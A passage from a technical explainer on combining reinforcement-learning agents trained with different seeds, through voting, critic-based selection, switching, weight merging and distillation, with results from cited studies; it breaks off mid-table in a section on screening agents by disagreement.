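Suppose a safe action is worth 100 points and a risky one 80. The agents often took the safe action in training, so their estimates of its value have a standard deviation of only 2 points. They rarely tried the risky one, so those estimates have a standard deviation of 20. A single agent's critic rates the risky action higher 16% of the time. With ten critics whose errors are independent, choosing the action with the highest single estimate selects the risky one 73% of the time. Averaging the ten estimates for each action before choosing reduces this to less than 0.1%.

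Averaging therefore protects against independent overestimates, but it gives up the theorem's guarantee.

Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated value may determine the action. They suggest continuing to train the critic that produced the value, so that a bad outcome lowers its estimate. A team that freezes its agents before deployment loses this correction.

In the main experiment, an agent moved through four rooms and collected objects whose rewards changed 250 times. By applying the rule to policies learned for earlier rewards, it earned more than twice the average return of an older method for reusing policies. The policies had been learned for different goals, so choosing among them probably helped more than choosing among agents that differ only in their seeds would.

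### Ten actors propose and ten critics choose

In *Learning to Run with Actor-Critic Ensemble*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used critics to choose among separately trained agents. They took second place in a contest to make a simulated human skeleton, moved by muscles, run as far as possible in ten seconds while avoiding obstacles (Kidziński, Mohanty and colleagues, 2018, *Learning to Run challenge solutions*).

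Huang and colleagues used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains an actor together with a critic. When a fast runner tripped on an obstacle, it began to flail and fell a few frames later. The researchers call an action that leads to this unstable state a "dooming action". They found that the critic usually gave such actions low ratings, but the actor proposed only one action per step, so there was no alternative.

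They therefore trained several actor-critic pairs separately. At each step, every actor proposed an action, and the agent took the action with the highest critic rating, averaging the ratings if there were several critics.

| Actors | Critics | Average reward | Highest reward | Falls in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 32.1 | 41.4 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 37.8 | 41.4 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 39.3 | 42.0 | 4 |

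Almost all the gain came from avoiding falls, since the highest reward hardly changed. The drop from 25 falls to seven is much larger than chance would explain. The further drop to four could be luck, although the average reward also rose.

The table does not show whether the single actor was the best of the ten. If some actors fell much less often than others, using only the best one might have closed much of the gap. Huang and colleagues also do not report whether small random variations of one actor's action would have given the critic enough to choose from. They found that actors trained with different settings worked better together than actors from different stages of the same training.

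Letting critics choose is not always better than averaging actions, as Januszewski and colleagues found with ED2.

### Taking over in the middle of a movement

When critics are used to choose an agent at every step, control can pass to another agent in the middle of a movement. Lan and colleagues' PPO agents often fell after taking over from an agent with a different seed. An exact critic would predict the fall and give the handover a low value, so this result is consistent with generalized policy improvement. But if the posture at the handover never appeared in a critic's training, its estimate of the handover's value may be badly wrong.

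In *Learning When to Switch*, Tidd, Cosgun and colleagues (2020) measured how much the timing of a switch between policies matters. They trained separate policies for a simulated two-legged robot to walk on flat ground, cross gaps, climb stairs and step over a raised block. In each of 2,500 trials, the robot had to pass seven obstacles in random order. The next obstacle was always given, so the only decision was when to switch policies.

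For each policy, Tidd and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the robot would get past the obstacle if that policy took over at that moment. The robot switched to the policy when the predicted chance of success reached 85%, or just before the obstacle if the prediction stayed below that level.

| Method | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| Switch at a random distance | 10.1% |
| Switch as soon as the obstacle comes into view | 60.1% |
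| Switch when the body is balanced over the feet | 66.8% |
| Switch when the network predicts success | 71.4% |
| Same, but policies trained without a shared starting posture | 0.7% |
| One policy trained on all obstacles together | 90.2% |

The policies in the second-to-last method were better on gaps and stairs than those in the other switching methods, and somewhat worse on the raised block. Switching among them failed because they had no postures in common. The other policies had all started training from the same standing position, so they shared states where one could take over from another.

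One policy trained on all the tasks did best, but it took about twice as long to train as a single specialist. The specialists differed in their tasks, not just their seeds. For agents that differ only in seed, the experiment mainly suggests that a team should test handovers between agents directly, since good results for each agent alone are weak evidence that handovers will work.

### A team of chess players

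The problem of losing balance doesn't arise in chess, because any player can continue from any position. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained ten players based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The ten players shared one network, which received the player's number as an extra input.

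Player 0 learned only from wins, draws and losses. The other nine also received a reward for playing differently:

$$r_i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert\psi_i - \psi_j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\,\phi\cdot(\psi_i - \psi_j)$$

Here $\phi$ describes where the pieces stand after a move, $\psi_i$ is its average over player $i$'s games, and $j$ is the player most similar to $i$. When the two players are closer than the target distance $\ell_0$, player $i$ earns reward for positions more typical of its own games than of player $j$'s. Beyond that distance, the reward changes sign, which draws the players back together. Without this limit, the players might become more different but play worse.

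To solve a puzzle, each player searched the position separately and estimated its value. The highest of several estimates tends to be too high (the winner's curse), so the main rule took all players whose estimates were within a small margin of the highest and chose the one with the lowest estimate.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with the largest search, averaged over three evaluations of one trained system. Under the ideal choice, a puzzle counts as solved if any player solved it.

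| Puzzle set | Puzzles | Ordinary AlphaZero | Player 0 | Chosen player | Ideal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Challenge | 15 | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose | 53 | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |

The relevant baseline is player 0, usually the best member of the team. On the Hard Talkchess and Lichess sets, the selection rule achieved about 60% to 70% of the possible gain over player 0. On the other three sets, it gained almost nothing, although some player often had the right answer. Having the right answer somewhere in the team is therefore much less useful when the rule can't recognise it.

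Zahavy and colleagues also tried choosing a player before any search, which would require one search instead of ten. This did no better than using player 0 alone. Switching between players within one search did not work well either.

To test the effect of seeds, they trained three ordinary AlphaZero networks with different seeds and a smaller training budget, then chose among them for each puzzle. This solved more puzzles than the network from the first seed, but they do not report a comparison with the best of the three. Three networks trained for diversity solved considerably more. On the Lichess puzzles, different players together also solved more than the best player did in repeated searches, so the gain did not come only from extra attempts.

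The team played ordinary AlphaZero from 74 openings, 500 times with each colour, and chose a player for each opening based on results in earlier games. On the Elo scale of chess strength, a 50-point lead means scoring about 57% against an opponent. Player 0 was 29.6 points stronger than AlphaZero, while the team was 50.3 points stronger with its main selection rule and 60.3 points stronger with an ideal choice of player.

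The 50.3 is probably a little too high. To score the choice in one game, Zahavy and colleagues ranked the players by their averages in the other 499. If two players have almost equal totals, the one that did better in the left-out game has the lower average in the rest. A rule that prefers the lower of two close averages therefore tends to pick the player that did better in the game being scored. Choosing the highest average has the opposite bias, and it gave a lead of about 40 points. The true figure is probably between the two, which still puts the team 10 to 20 points ahead of its best member.

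The ideal choice seems to be made and scored on the same games, so part of its lead may also be luck. When the team chose players using 90 sets of games and scored them on 30 others, choosing by opening still improved the results.

### Learning from returns which agent to use

A team without reliable critics can let the agents' returns decide. Microsoft Research's *Reliability in Reinforcement Learning* recommends this as a response to seed variance: train several algorithms and let a selector learn which to use. Laroche and Féraud (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Selection*, developed the method. Before each episode, the selector picks the agent with the highest value of

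$$\bar x_k + \sqrt{\xi\,\frac{\ln n}{n_k}}$$

where $\bar x_k$ is agent $k$'s average return so far, $n_k$ the number of episodes it has controlled, $n$ the total number of episodes and $\xi$ a constant that sets how much to explore. An agent with few episodes gets a large bonus, so the selector keeps trying it until its average is clearly too low.

All the agents learn from every episode, whichever one controls it. To keep the comparison fair, the selector works in stages, each twice as long as the last. The agents update their policies only between stages, and the selector resets its averages at the start of each stage.

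The selector loses some return while it explores. Telling apart two agents whose expected returns differ by $\Delta$ takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so halving the difference quadruples the number. Each episode given to the worse agent loses $\Delta$ on average, so the total loss is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$. If the difference is too small to detect in the available episodes, the selector keeps using both agents, but each episode given to the worse one loses little return.

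If agents A and B succeed in 80% and 97% of episodes in real use, running each for about 50 episodes would usually show that B is better. A would fail about ten times and B once or twice. Choosing between them during use could therefore correct for a misleading test score, but only where such failures are acceptable.

When the agents are no longer training, a selector that chooses among them during use approaches the performance of the best single agent but cannot exceed it on average, because it chooses without knowing what the next episode will bring. It tests the agents during real use rather than beforehand. This gives it an advantage over using one agent chosen by earlier testing when the test represented real conditions badly or when conditions change over time.

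Laroche and Féraud tested the method on a negotiation game in which two parties had to agree on one of four options. Averaged over 1,000 runs, a selector with two learning algorithms outscored the better algorithm alone by only about 0.002 points per dialogue, while a fixed comparison policy scored 1. They explain that the algorithm that was best on average did not produce the best policy in every run, and the selector could adapt to each run.

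Laroche and Féraud also trained six networks on the Atari game Q*bert, with two random initialisations of each of three designs. The selector finished ahead of each individual network in the comparison, but this was only one run, and they caution that the improvement may be due to chance.

### Letting a language model recognise the situation

A selector can beat the best single agent if it also takes the current situation into account. In May 2025, Song, Hao and colleagues published such a method for the weak Atari agents whose votes did no better than the best single agent. They used GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, to divide a game's possible states into a few kinds of situation, based on a description of the game. The model then classified the screen every 30 steps while the team recorded each agent's average reward in each kind of situation. In use, the model again classified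 the situation every 30 steps, and the agent with the highest average reward for it took over.

This method beat the best single agent in 12 of 13 games and lost only in Up'n Down. It beat the majority vote in all 13. The table shows some of the average scores.

| Game | Best single agent | Majority vote | Switching by situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BattleZone | 5,200 | 5,000 | 10,400 |
| Chopper Command | 740 | 680 | 1,020 |
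| Ms. Pac-Man | 874 | 442 | 1,116 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 5,500 | 5,360 | 5,600 |
| Up'n Down | 1,928 | 1,220 | 1,852 |

Each score comes from only five repeats, and the repeats vary so much that the lead over the best agent is not statistically significant in any single game. Even in BattleZone, where the average score doubled, the standard deviation was about 4,200 points. Still, winning 12 of 13 games would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good (p ≈ 0.003).

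The agents differed only in their seeds, so this is the most direct evidence that switching between agents trained with different seeds can beat using the best one. But all of them were poorly trained, and stronger agents may have fewer weaknesses for the others to make up for.

The method's scores also differ from action values because they count only the reward an agent collects while a situation lasts. An agent that gains points quickly by moving into danger could rank first in a situation even if it usually loses a life soon after the situation ends. Generalized policy improvement therefore gives no guarantee here, even if the language model identifies every situation correctly.

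## Can several trained agents be merged into one network?

Voting, averaging actions and switching all keep several networks in use. *Weight averaging* merges them into a single network of the original size. If $\theta_i$ is the list of all the weights of agent $i$, the merged network has the weights

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i$$

This needs no further training, but the merged network can be far worse than every agent that went into it.

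### Two good networks with a useless average

Consider a tiny network that balances a rod. Its input $x$ is the rod's tilt, positive to the right and negative to the left, and its output is a torque. Between input and output are two units, each of which stays at zero unless its own input is positive:

$$\text{torque} = v_1\max(0,\,w_1x) + v_2\max(0,\,w_2x)$$

| Network | $w_1$ | $v_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_2$ | Torque |
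|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | $-x$ |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | $-x$ |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In network A, unit 1 responds to a tilt to the right and unit 2 to a tilt to the left. In network B, the two units have swapped roles. Both networks produce the same corrective torque, but a network with their average weights always produces zero torque. Averaging the two networks' outputs would have given the correct torque.

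The damage grows gradually. A mixture with weight $1-\lambda$ on A and $\lambda$ on B outputs $-(1-2\lambda)^2x$, so a quarter of the way from A to B, the push has already fallen to a quarter of its strength.

A layer with 256 units has more than $10^{500}$ possible orders, all of which compute the same function. Two runs that start from different random weights have no reason to settle on the same one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging*, give this as one reason why plain averaging fails. They measure the damage with the *performance barrier*:

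$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\;\frac{T(\theta_A)+T(\theta_B)}{2} - T\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)$$

Here $T$ is a measure of performance, such as expected return. If A and B both have a return of 900 and their average has a return of zero, the barrier is 900. Two networks are *linearly connected* if the barrier is close to zero, so every mixture on the line between them performs about as well as they do.

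### Why a shared starting point helps

Runs that start from the same trained network usually avoid the problem of unit order, because the units already have their roles and further training only adjusts them. Frankle and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained from the same early checkpoint can be linearly connected, meaning that error does not rise much along the straight line between their weights.

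Averaging may then even improve on the individual runs. Suppose the final weights of run $i$ are

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + s + n_i$$

where $\theta_0$ is the shared starting point, $s$ is a change that every run makes because the task demands it, and $n_i$ is a change peculiar to the seed. The average of $N$ runs is $\theta_0 + s + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i n_i$. It keeps the common change in full. If the seeds' own changes are independent and of similar size, what remains of them is only about $1/\sqrt N$ as long as one of them.

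Wortsman and colleagues popularised the method in 2022 under the name *model soups*. They averaged several versions of one pretrained model that had each been fine-tuned, or trained further, and found the average at least as good as its members. Their greedy rule starts with the model that has the highest validation score, tries adding the others one at a time, and keeps an addition only if the averaged network's validation score does not fall.

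On the validation set, a greedy soup therefore never scores below the best single model, and if every addition lowers the score, the result is that model alone. This guarantee does not extend to new data. Each attempted addition is another choice made on the same validation set, so the winner's curse inflates the final validation score.

Two later methods brought soups to reinforcement learning. Rewarded soups (2023) train one policy for each of several rewards and mix their weights to trade the rewards off against each other. WARP (2024) is closer to the problem of seed variance, because it merges reinforcement-learning runs that start from one pretrained model:

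1. Train several policies independently from the same starting weights $\theta_0$.
2. Merge their weights into one network, $\theta_{\text{merged}}$.
3. Move the merged weights part of the way back to the start, to $\theta_0 + \eta\,(\theta_{\text{merged}} - \theta_0)$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1.

The last step is there because reinforcement learning raises the reward but also moves a model away from its original behaviour. A smaller $\eta$ preserves more of that behaviour but yields less reward.

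### Control policies are harder to merge

Sharing the initial weights was not enough to make merging work for a simulated two-legged runner. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) had two simulated teachers compare clips of the runner's behaviour. Teacher A gave more importance to speed and teacher B to saving energy. The researchers learned a reward from each teacher's choices, trained a pair of SAC policies from the same initialisation, one on each reward, and then mixed their weights. The table shows average returns over five seeds, scored by each teacher's true standard.

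| Weight on policy B | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The equal mixture earned only about a third as much as the mixtures near either end. If the mixtures at 0.2 and 0.8 are treated as the two networks, the barrier between them is at least 1,560 points for teacher A. Adikari and colleagues suggest that averaging works only while the trained models stay in one linearly connected region. These policies probably learned most of their skill after they had separated, whereas a pretrained language model has most of its skill before the runs begin. The different rewards may also have driven the policies apart, so we can't tell from this result what would happen if two seeds trained on the same reward were averaged.

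If the order of the units is the problem, a team can try to reorder them before averaging. In the two-unit example, swapping the units of network B turns it into network A, and the average is then a working network. For larger networks, a reordering changes the weights $W^{\ell}$ of layer $\ell$ to

$$P^{\ell+1}\,W^{\ell}\,(P^{\ell})^{-1}$$

where each $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only rearranges units. $P^{\ell+1}$ rearranges the layer's outputs and $(P^{\ell})^{-1}$ undoes the rearrangement of its inputs, so the network computes the same function as before.

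Wang, Zhang and colleagues search for good reorderings with Fleet-Merge. It averages all the policies, then reorders the units in each policy so that mixtures of that policy and the average imitate recorded demonstrations well. It repeats these two steps several times. Because an order cannot change by small steps, the search uses "soft" permutations, in which a unit can be, for example, 70% in one position and 30% in another. The method rounds these to a true order at the end of each repetition.

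In one test, the team merged pairs of policies trained on the same demonstrations of robot tool use, which resembles merging two seeds. Aligning the units before averaging left a much smaller performance barrier than plain averaging. On some tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, the barrier almost disappeared. However, these policies had all learned to imitate the same behaviour, whereas reinforcement-learning agents from different seeds may each have found a different way to do the task.

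Reordering units cannot remove the barrier between agents with incompatible plans. By Cao and colleagues' continuity argument, if one agent passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, some mixture of their weights must hit the obstacle or miss the goal. That mixture may not be the equal one.

### Merging seeds of one language task

Language models are better candidates for merging because their training runs normally start from the same pretrained weights. The most detailed test across seeds comes from Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*. They fine-tuned Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one of several described options, from one checkpoint with four seeds. They used labelled examples, not reinforcement learning.

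Fine-tuning changed the weight vector by only 0.44% of its length, and two seeds ended up 0.47% apart. The changes made by different seeds had a cosine of about 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the formula with $s$ and $n_i$ holds, the change shared by the seeds makes up about 42% of the squared length of each seed's change, and the rest is specific to that seed.

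The network merged from all four seeds by averaging answered 92.5% of 743 test questions correctly, compared with 92.1% for the average seed and 92.6% for the best one. The 95% interval for the gain over the average seed runs from −0.6 to +1.3 points. Khan and colleagues also averaged smaller groups of seeds, tested them on questions in other languages, and repeated the experiment with a second training recipe. The merged networks beat their average member in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. They beat their best member in only two, with scores from 1.8 points below it to 0.7 above. Averaging seeds therefore protected against a below-average run, but was no better than picking the best one.

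The measured barrier was 0.7 points (95% interval 0.1 to 1.5) between two of the seeds and 0.1 points between two seeds of the other recipe. Even the larger barrier amounts to only about five of the 743 questions. It is probably an overestimate, because it uses the lowest of nine noisy scores along the line between the two seeds. That lowest score was only a tenth of the way from one end, where the mixture has hardly changed, so the dip may just be noise.

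In *CHORUS*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write test programs for chip designs. A simulator runs each program and reports how much of the design the program exercised, and the model can use the report to revise the program. Three runs used the same reward, data and settings, but each started from a different stage of the same earlier supervised training.

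The three runs reached their coverage targets in 85.8%, 84.6% and 85.5% of trials, and the network made by averaging their weights did so in 86.7%. With 83 designs and five trials for each, its lead over the best run is about four trials out of 415. The paper reports one training run per configuration, so this lead could easily be luck. Still, the runs were close enough to merge without obvious damage. DARE-TIES, a more elaborate merging method, scored between 77.6% and 86.0% depending on which run served as its base.

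Overall scores were similar, but results on individual designs differed widely. On an image filter, the three runs passed 100%, 60% and 0% of trials, and the merged model matched the best run at 100%. On a colour converter, the runs passed 100%, 80% and 0%, and the merged model passed only 60%.

### Merging specialists is a different problem

Most research on merging is about *specialists*, models that have each learned a different task. If five specialists each make their own useful change $s_i$, plain averaging keeps only a fifth of each one, a disadvantage it doesn't have when the models differ only in seed.

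*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares ways of merging five copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each trained by reinforcement learning on one of mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and tool use. The starting model averaged 48.0 points over nine benchmarks. Plain averaging of the five specialists gave 53.7, and TIES gave 61.0. TIES discards the smallest changes from training. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining increases or decreases have the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction, so a large change from one specialist is less diluted.

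Models trained with reinforcement learning seem to merge better than models trained on supervised examples. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five separate tasks, once with supervised examples and once with GRPO. They merged the specialists in pairs with four methods. The supervised models lost 18% to 22% of their performance on average, and the GRPO models lost 7% to 17%. The advantage was smallest for plain averaging, where the losses were 22% and 17%. Even with GRPO, plain averaging cut the score on logic puzzles from 85.2 to 37.8.

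The likely reason is that reinforcement learning moved the weights less. On mathematics, the change had a length of 0.78 with GRPO and 6.5 with supervised training. Ren and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning also slows down as a model masters its task. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, GRPO scales each update by

$$A = \frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward for one answer and $p$ the share of correct answers. The average size of $A$ is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls from 1 when half the answers are correct to 0.2 when 99% are. Supervised training keeps pushing the model towards the given text even when its own answers are already correct. Small changes should help when merging seeds too, although this experiment merged only specialists.

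*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) compared merged models with one trained on all the tasks at once, using AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. A specialist trained on the easiest tasks completed 12.5% of 168 test tasks, and one trained on the medium tasks completed 13.7%. Two ways of merging them gave 14.3% and 15.5%, and joint training gave 16.1%. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the comparison could have missed large ones, since the 95% interval for the jointly trained model alone runs from 10.7% to 21.4%.

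With partial credit for unfinished tasks, the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46, significantly below the jointly trained model (0.54) and the better specialist (0.52). McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the merged models completed slightly more tasks than that specialist and each model came from a single seed.

Khan and colleagues compared merging networks with combining their predictions in an ensemble, again using specialists. Four versions of Laya had each learned one extra skill, such as ignoring misleading instructions in a text. The table shows how much of the specialists' gains each combination kept, and its accuracy on the general task all four had learned.

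| Combination of four specialists | Share of special skills kept | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average specialist, used alone | 100% of its own skill | 93.0% |
| Averaged weights | 52% | 94.3% |
| Averaged probabilities | 28% | 94.6% |
| Most confident member decides | 54% | 95.0% |

Averaging probabilities did badly on the special skills because the three members without a skill can outweigh the one that has it. The general task is better evidence about seed variance, since every member learned it from the same examples. On that task, averaging the weights gave most of the ensemble's gain with a single network, and the differences between the three combinations are within the margin of error.

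The specialists' training seeds still affected the averaged network. When Khan and colleagues replaced one of the four specialists with a version trained from another seed, the averaged network kept between 46% and 55% of the skills, depending on the seed.

Only a few of these experiments bear directly on seed variance:

| Study | What the merged networks had learned | Reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
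| Khan and colleagues | One task with different seeds; also specialists | No |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | One set of demonstrations; also different tasks | No |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues | One task, from successive checkpoints | Yes |
| Adikari and colleagues | Two different rewards | Yes |
| Ren and colleagues | Different tasks | Both kinds |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Different tasks | Yes |
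| McClendon | Easy and medium tasks | Yes |

None of the seven merges reinforcement-learning runs that differ only in their seed. *CHORUS* comes closest, but its runs started from different checkpoints, which may have made them more varied than different seeds alone would.

### Training one student on several teachers

*Distillation* also produces a single network, by training a new one (the student) to reproduce the outputs of one or more trained networks (the teachers). Because the student copies outputs rather than weights, the teachers can have different designs, sizes and starting points. Distillation is therefore an option for pendulum agents trained from scratch, whose weights a team could not safely average.

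The student can learn from recordings of the teachers, or it can act for itself while a teacher judges each step. The second form, *on-policy distillation*, trains the student in situations that its own actions lead to, including ones that no teacher would have reached. In *CHORUS*, the student writes a program and a teacher rates every token (a word or piece of a word) in it:

$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid c_t)$$

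Here $y_t$ is the token the student chose and $c_t$ is everything before it. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, $r_t$ is positive and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, training makes it less likely.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues used one of their three runs as the student and the other two as teachers. For each chip design, the student wrote four programs and each teacher wrote two, and the simulator scored them all. The student then learned from the teacher with the best program, but only if that program beat all of the student's. Otherwise, training skipped the design.

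After 100 updates, the student passed 88.0% of trials, compared with 85.8% for the best of the three runs and 86.7% for their averaged weights. Another 100 updates of ordinary reinforcement learning left the same student at 85.1%, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. A variant that copied the better teacher even when that teacher had not beaten the student reached only 86.3%. The 88.0% is the best result among five variants scored on the same benchmark, so it is probably a little too high.

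The paper compares these results with an ideal choice of run for each design, which would pass 90.8% of trials. That figure is also inflated, because the same five trials determine both the best run and its measured success rate. If three runs each had a true success rate of 80% on a design, the best of their three measured rates would average about 94%. So the student may have closed more of the real gap than the figures suggest.

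For the five specialists in *To Mix or To Merge*, on-policy distillation was only slightly better than a good merge, averaging 61.6 points compared with 61.0 for TIES. Distillation on the teachers' own answers averaged 60.5.

Distillation can also reproduce the problem of incompatible plans. If two pendulum teachers start with equal and opposite pushes, a student that minimises its average squared error from both learns not to push at all. Training the student on one teacher's output at a time, as *CHORUS* does for each design, avoids this as long as the same teacher is used throughout a manoeuvre.

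Some evidence comes from agents that differ only in their seeds. Lindenberg and colleagues trained Atari agents on pooled predictions, and the agents did well when playing alone. However, they learned from one another while still training, so this was not ordinary distillation.

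## What does each approach cost, and can the two be joined?

Picking the best of five agents requires training all five, and so does combining them by voting, taking turns or merging them into one network. After training, selection discards four of the agents, whereas an ensemble runs all five for every action.

| | Champion | Vote or average | Switching | Merged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 5 | 5 | 5, sometimes plus a selector | 5, usually from one starting network |
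| Main use of test episodes | Ranking the agents | Checking the ensemble | Finding the best agent for each situation | Checking the merged network |
| Networks run per action | 1 | 5 | 1 plus a selector, or all agents and their critics | 1 |
| Networks in memory | 1 | 5 | 5 or more | 1 |
| What to inspect | One network | Five networks and their joint action | Five networks, the selector and 20 possible handovers | One network |

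The extra delay is negligible for a pendulum, whose networks are tiny, but not for large robot policies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) reports the delay from running several copies of a policy to measure their disagreement. With two copies, each decision took 1.53 times as long as with one (89 milliseconds more), and with four it took 2.48 times as long (251 milliseconds more). Running the copies on separate processors can shorten the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

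Ensemble members can also share most of their layers, but Lin, D'Oro and colleagues found that this makes them more alike. *POETS* (2026), a method for language models, shares layers this way and adds only 7.7% to the total computing time. Its results stopped improving beyond about eight members. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), which trains language models on rewards they generate themselves, recommends only two members, because larger ensembles gained little from the same number of training samples and multiplied the memory needed.

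### Dividing one test budget

Suppose a team has trained five agents and can run at most 500 test episodes. As in the earlier example, true performance has a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, and an agent's return has a standard deviation of 30 points across episodes.

The team could pick a champion by running each agent for 80 episodes, then test the champion on 100 new ones. The champion's true lead over an average run would then be 11.0 points, close to the 11.6 that perfect scoring would give. Its final score would have a standard error of 3 points.

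For a vote, ten episodes per agent would be enough to find outright failures. Testing the vote on the other 450 episodes would give a standard error of about 1.4 points. A merged network could use the same plan. Switching between agents needs more data because the team has to score every agent in every kind of situation. With four kinds, 400 episodes allow only 20 for each combination, which raises the standard error of each score from 3.4 points to 6.7.

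Finding out whether the vote beats the champion is harder. If the team spends 300 episodes choosing the champion and then tests the champion and the vote on 100 new episodes each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95% interval of about ±8 points. The team could easily miss a true advantage of 5 points.

Voting also takes more computation than using a single agent. If each of five training runs lasts 10 million steps, together they need at least 50 million network evaluations to choose actions. A vote among the five agents needs four more evaluations per action than a single agent does, or 4,000 more per episode of 1,000 steps, so the extra evaluations reach 50 million after 12,500 episodes. Matching the full computation of training would take more episodes, because training also computes updates.

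### One longer or larger run instead

The team could have used the same amount of computation for a single run five times as long. In the example, that run would have to finish 11 points above an ordinary run to match the champion. Separate runs have the advantage that five machines can train them at the same time.

Giving a single agent more data or a larger network may help little or even lower its performance. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes diminishing returns when PPO collects experience from tens of thousands of simulated environments at once, because a single policy keeps producing similar episodes. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) found that enlarging the network of BBF, a strong algorithm, lowered its performance on Atari 100K, a benchmark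 that allows little training on each game. Performance rose when they divided the added capacity among largely independent learners and averaged their value estimates.

A single run can also still fail outright. If 30% of runs fail and longer training prevents half of those failures, the single run still has a 15% chance of failing. The chance that five separate runs all fail is 0.24%.

### A fair comparison

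A fair test has to treat selection and combination as complete procedures:

1. Train a group of five runs that differ only in their seeds.
2. On one set of episodes, choose the champion and settle every detail of the combination, such as its members and voting rule.
3. Run the champion and the combination on new episodes, using the same starting positions for both.
4. Compare their average returns and their worst results, for instance the mean return in the worst 5% of episodes.
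5. Repeat all of this with many new groups of runs.

Testing on new episodes removes the winner's curse from the champion's score, but it compares only one champion with one combination. To learn which procedure to use next time, a team would need to compare the two on new groups of trained agents. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about choosing an algorithm's settings. Researchers often pick the best settings from a few runs and then test them on many new ones. This gives a precise estimate for the chosen settings but ignores the possibility that a different set of runs would have led to a different choice.

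Their remedy is to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice. To save computation, they train the runs once and resample them many times. A team with 30 agents could likewise form 142,506 different groups of five. It should draw each group without replacement, because otherwise about 30% of groups would contain an agent more than once and give it extra votes. The groups overlap heavily, so the uncertainty is still that of a sample of only 30 runs.

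Rare failures take the most runs to detect. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN runs did very badly on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no such failure. The interquartile mean, a popular summary, discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so it would hide these failures even when they occur. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one of the worst 5% of groups, a team would need 59 independent groups of five runs, or 295 runs in total.

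Both approaches also need equal tuning. If a team tries 20 voting rules and compares the best one with an agent chosen by only one method, the comparison favors voting.

### Removing bad members before the vote

Selection and voting work well together if the team first removes failed runs. If 30% of runs fail, an unscreened vote of five agents has a majority of failed runs 16% of the time. If a quick test identifies every failed run, the vote fails only when all five runs fail, which happens 0.24% of the time.

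The test does not have to be perfect. If it misses one failed run in ten but never rejects a working one, the working agents lack a majority in 1.6% of groups, including ties. Getting five working members takes about seven training runs on average.

A quick test of returns cannot remove agents that fail only under new conditions. For this, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, used disagreement between agents. They reasoned that good agents tend to make similar decisions, while bad ones go wrong in different ways. Each agent's *disagreement score* is

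$$\text{DS}_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\;\max_{x \in \Psi}\, d\big(\pi_i(x), \pi_j(x)\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of agents, $\Psi$ is the range of situations the agents may meet and $d$ is the distance between two actions. The procedure removes the quarter of agents with the highest scores, recalculates the rest, and repeats until the scores are similar. It needs no rewards from the new conditions.

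Amir and colleagues tried this on two small control tasks and on Aurora, a system that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. For each task, they took 16 agents that differed only in their seeds and did well under ordinary conditions.

| Task and new condition | Agents that failed there | Agents kept | Kept agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a longer platform | 11 of 16 | 3 | 0 |
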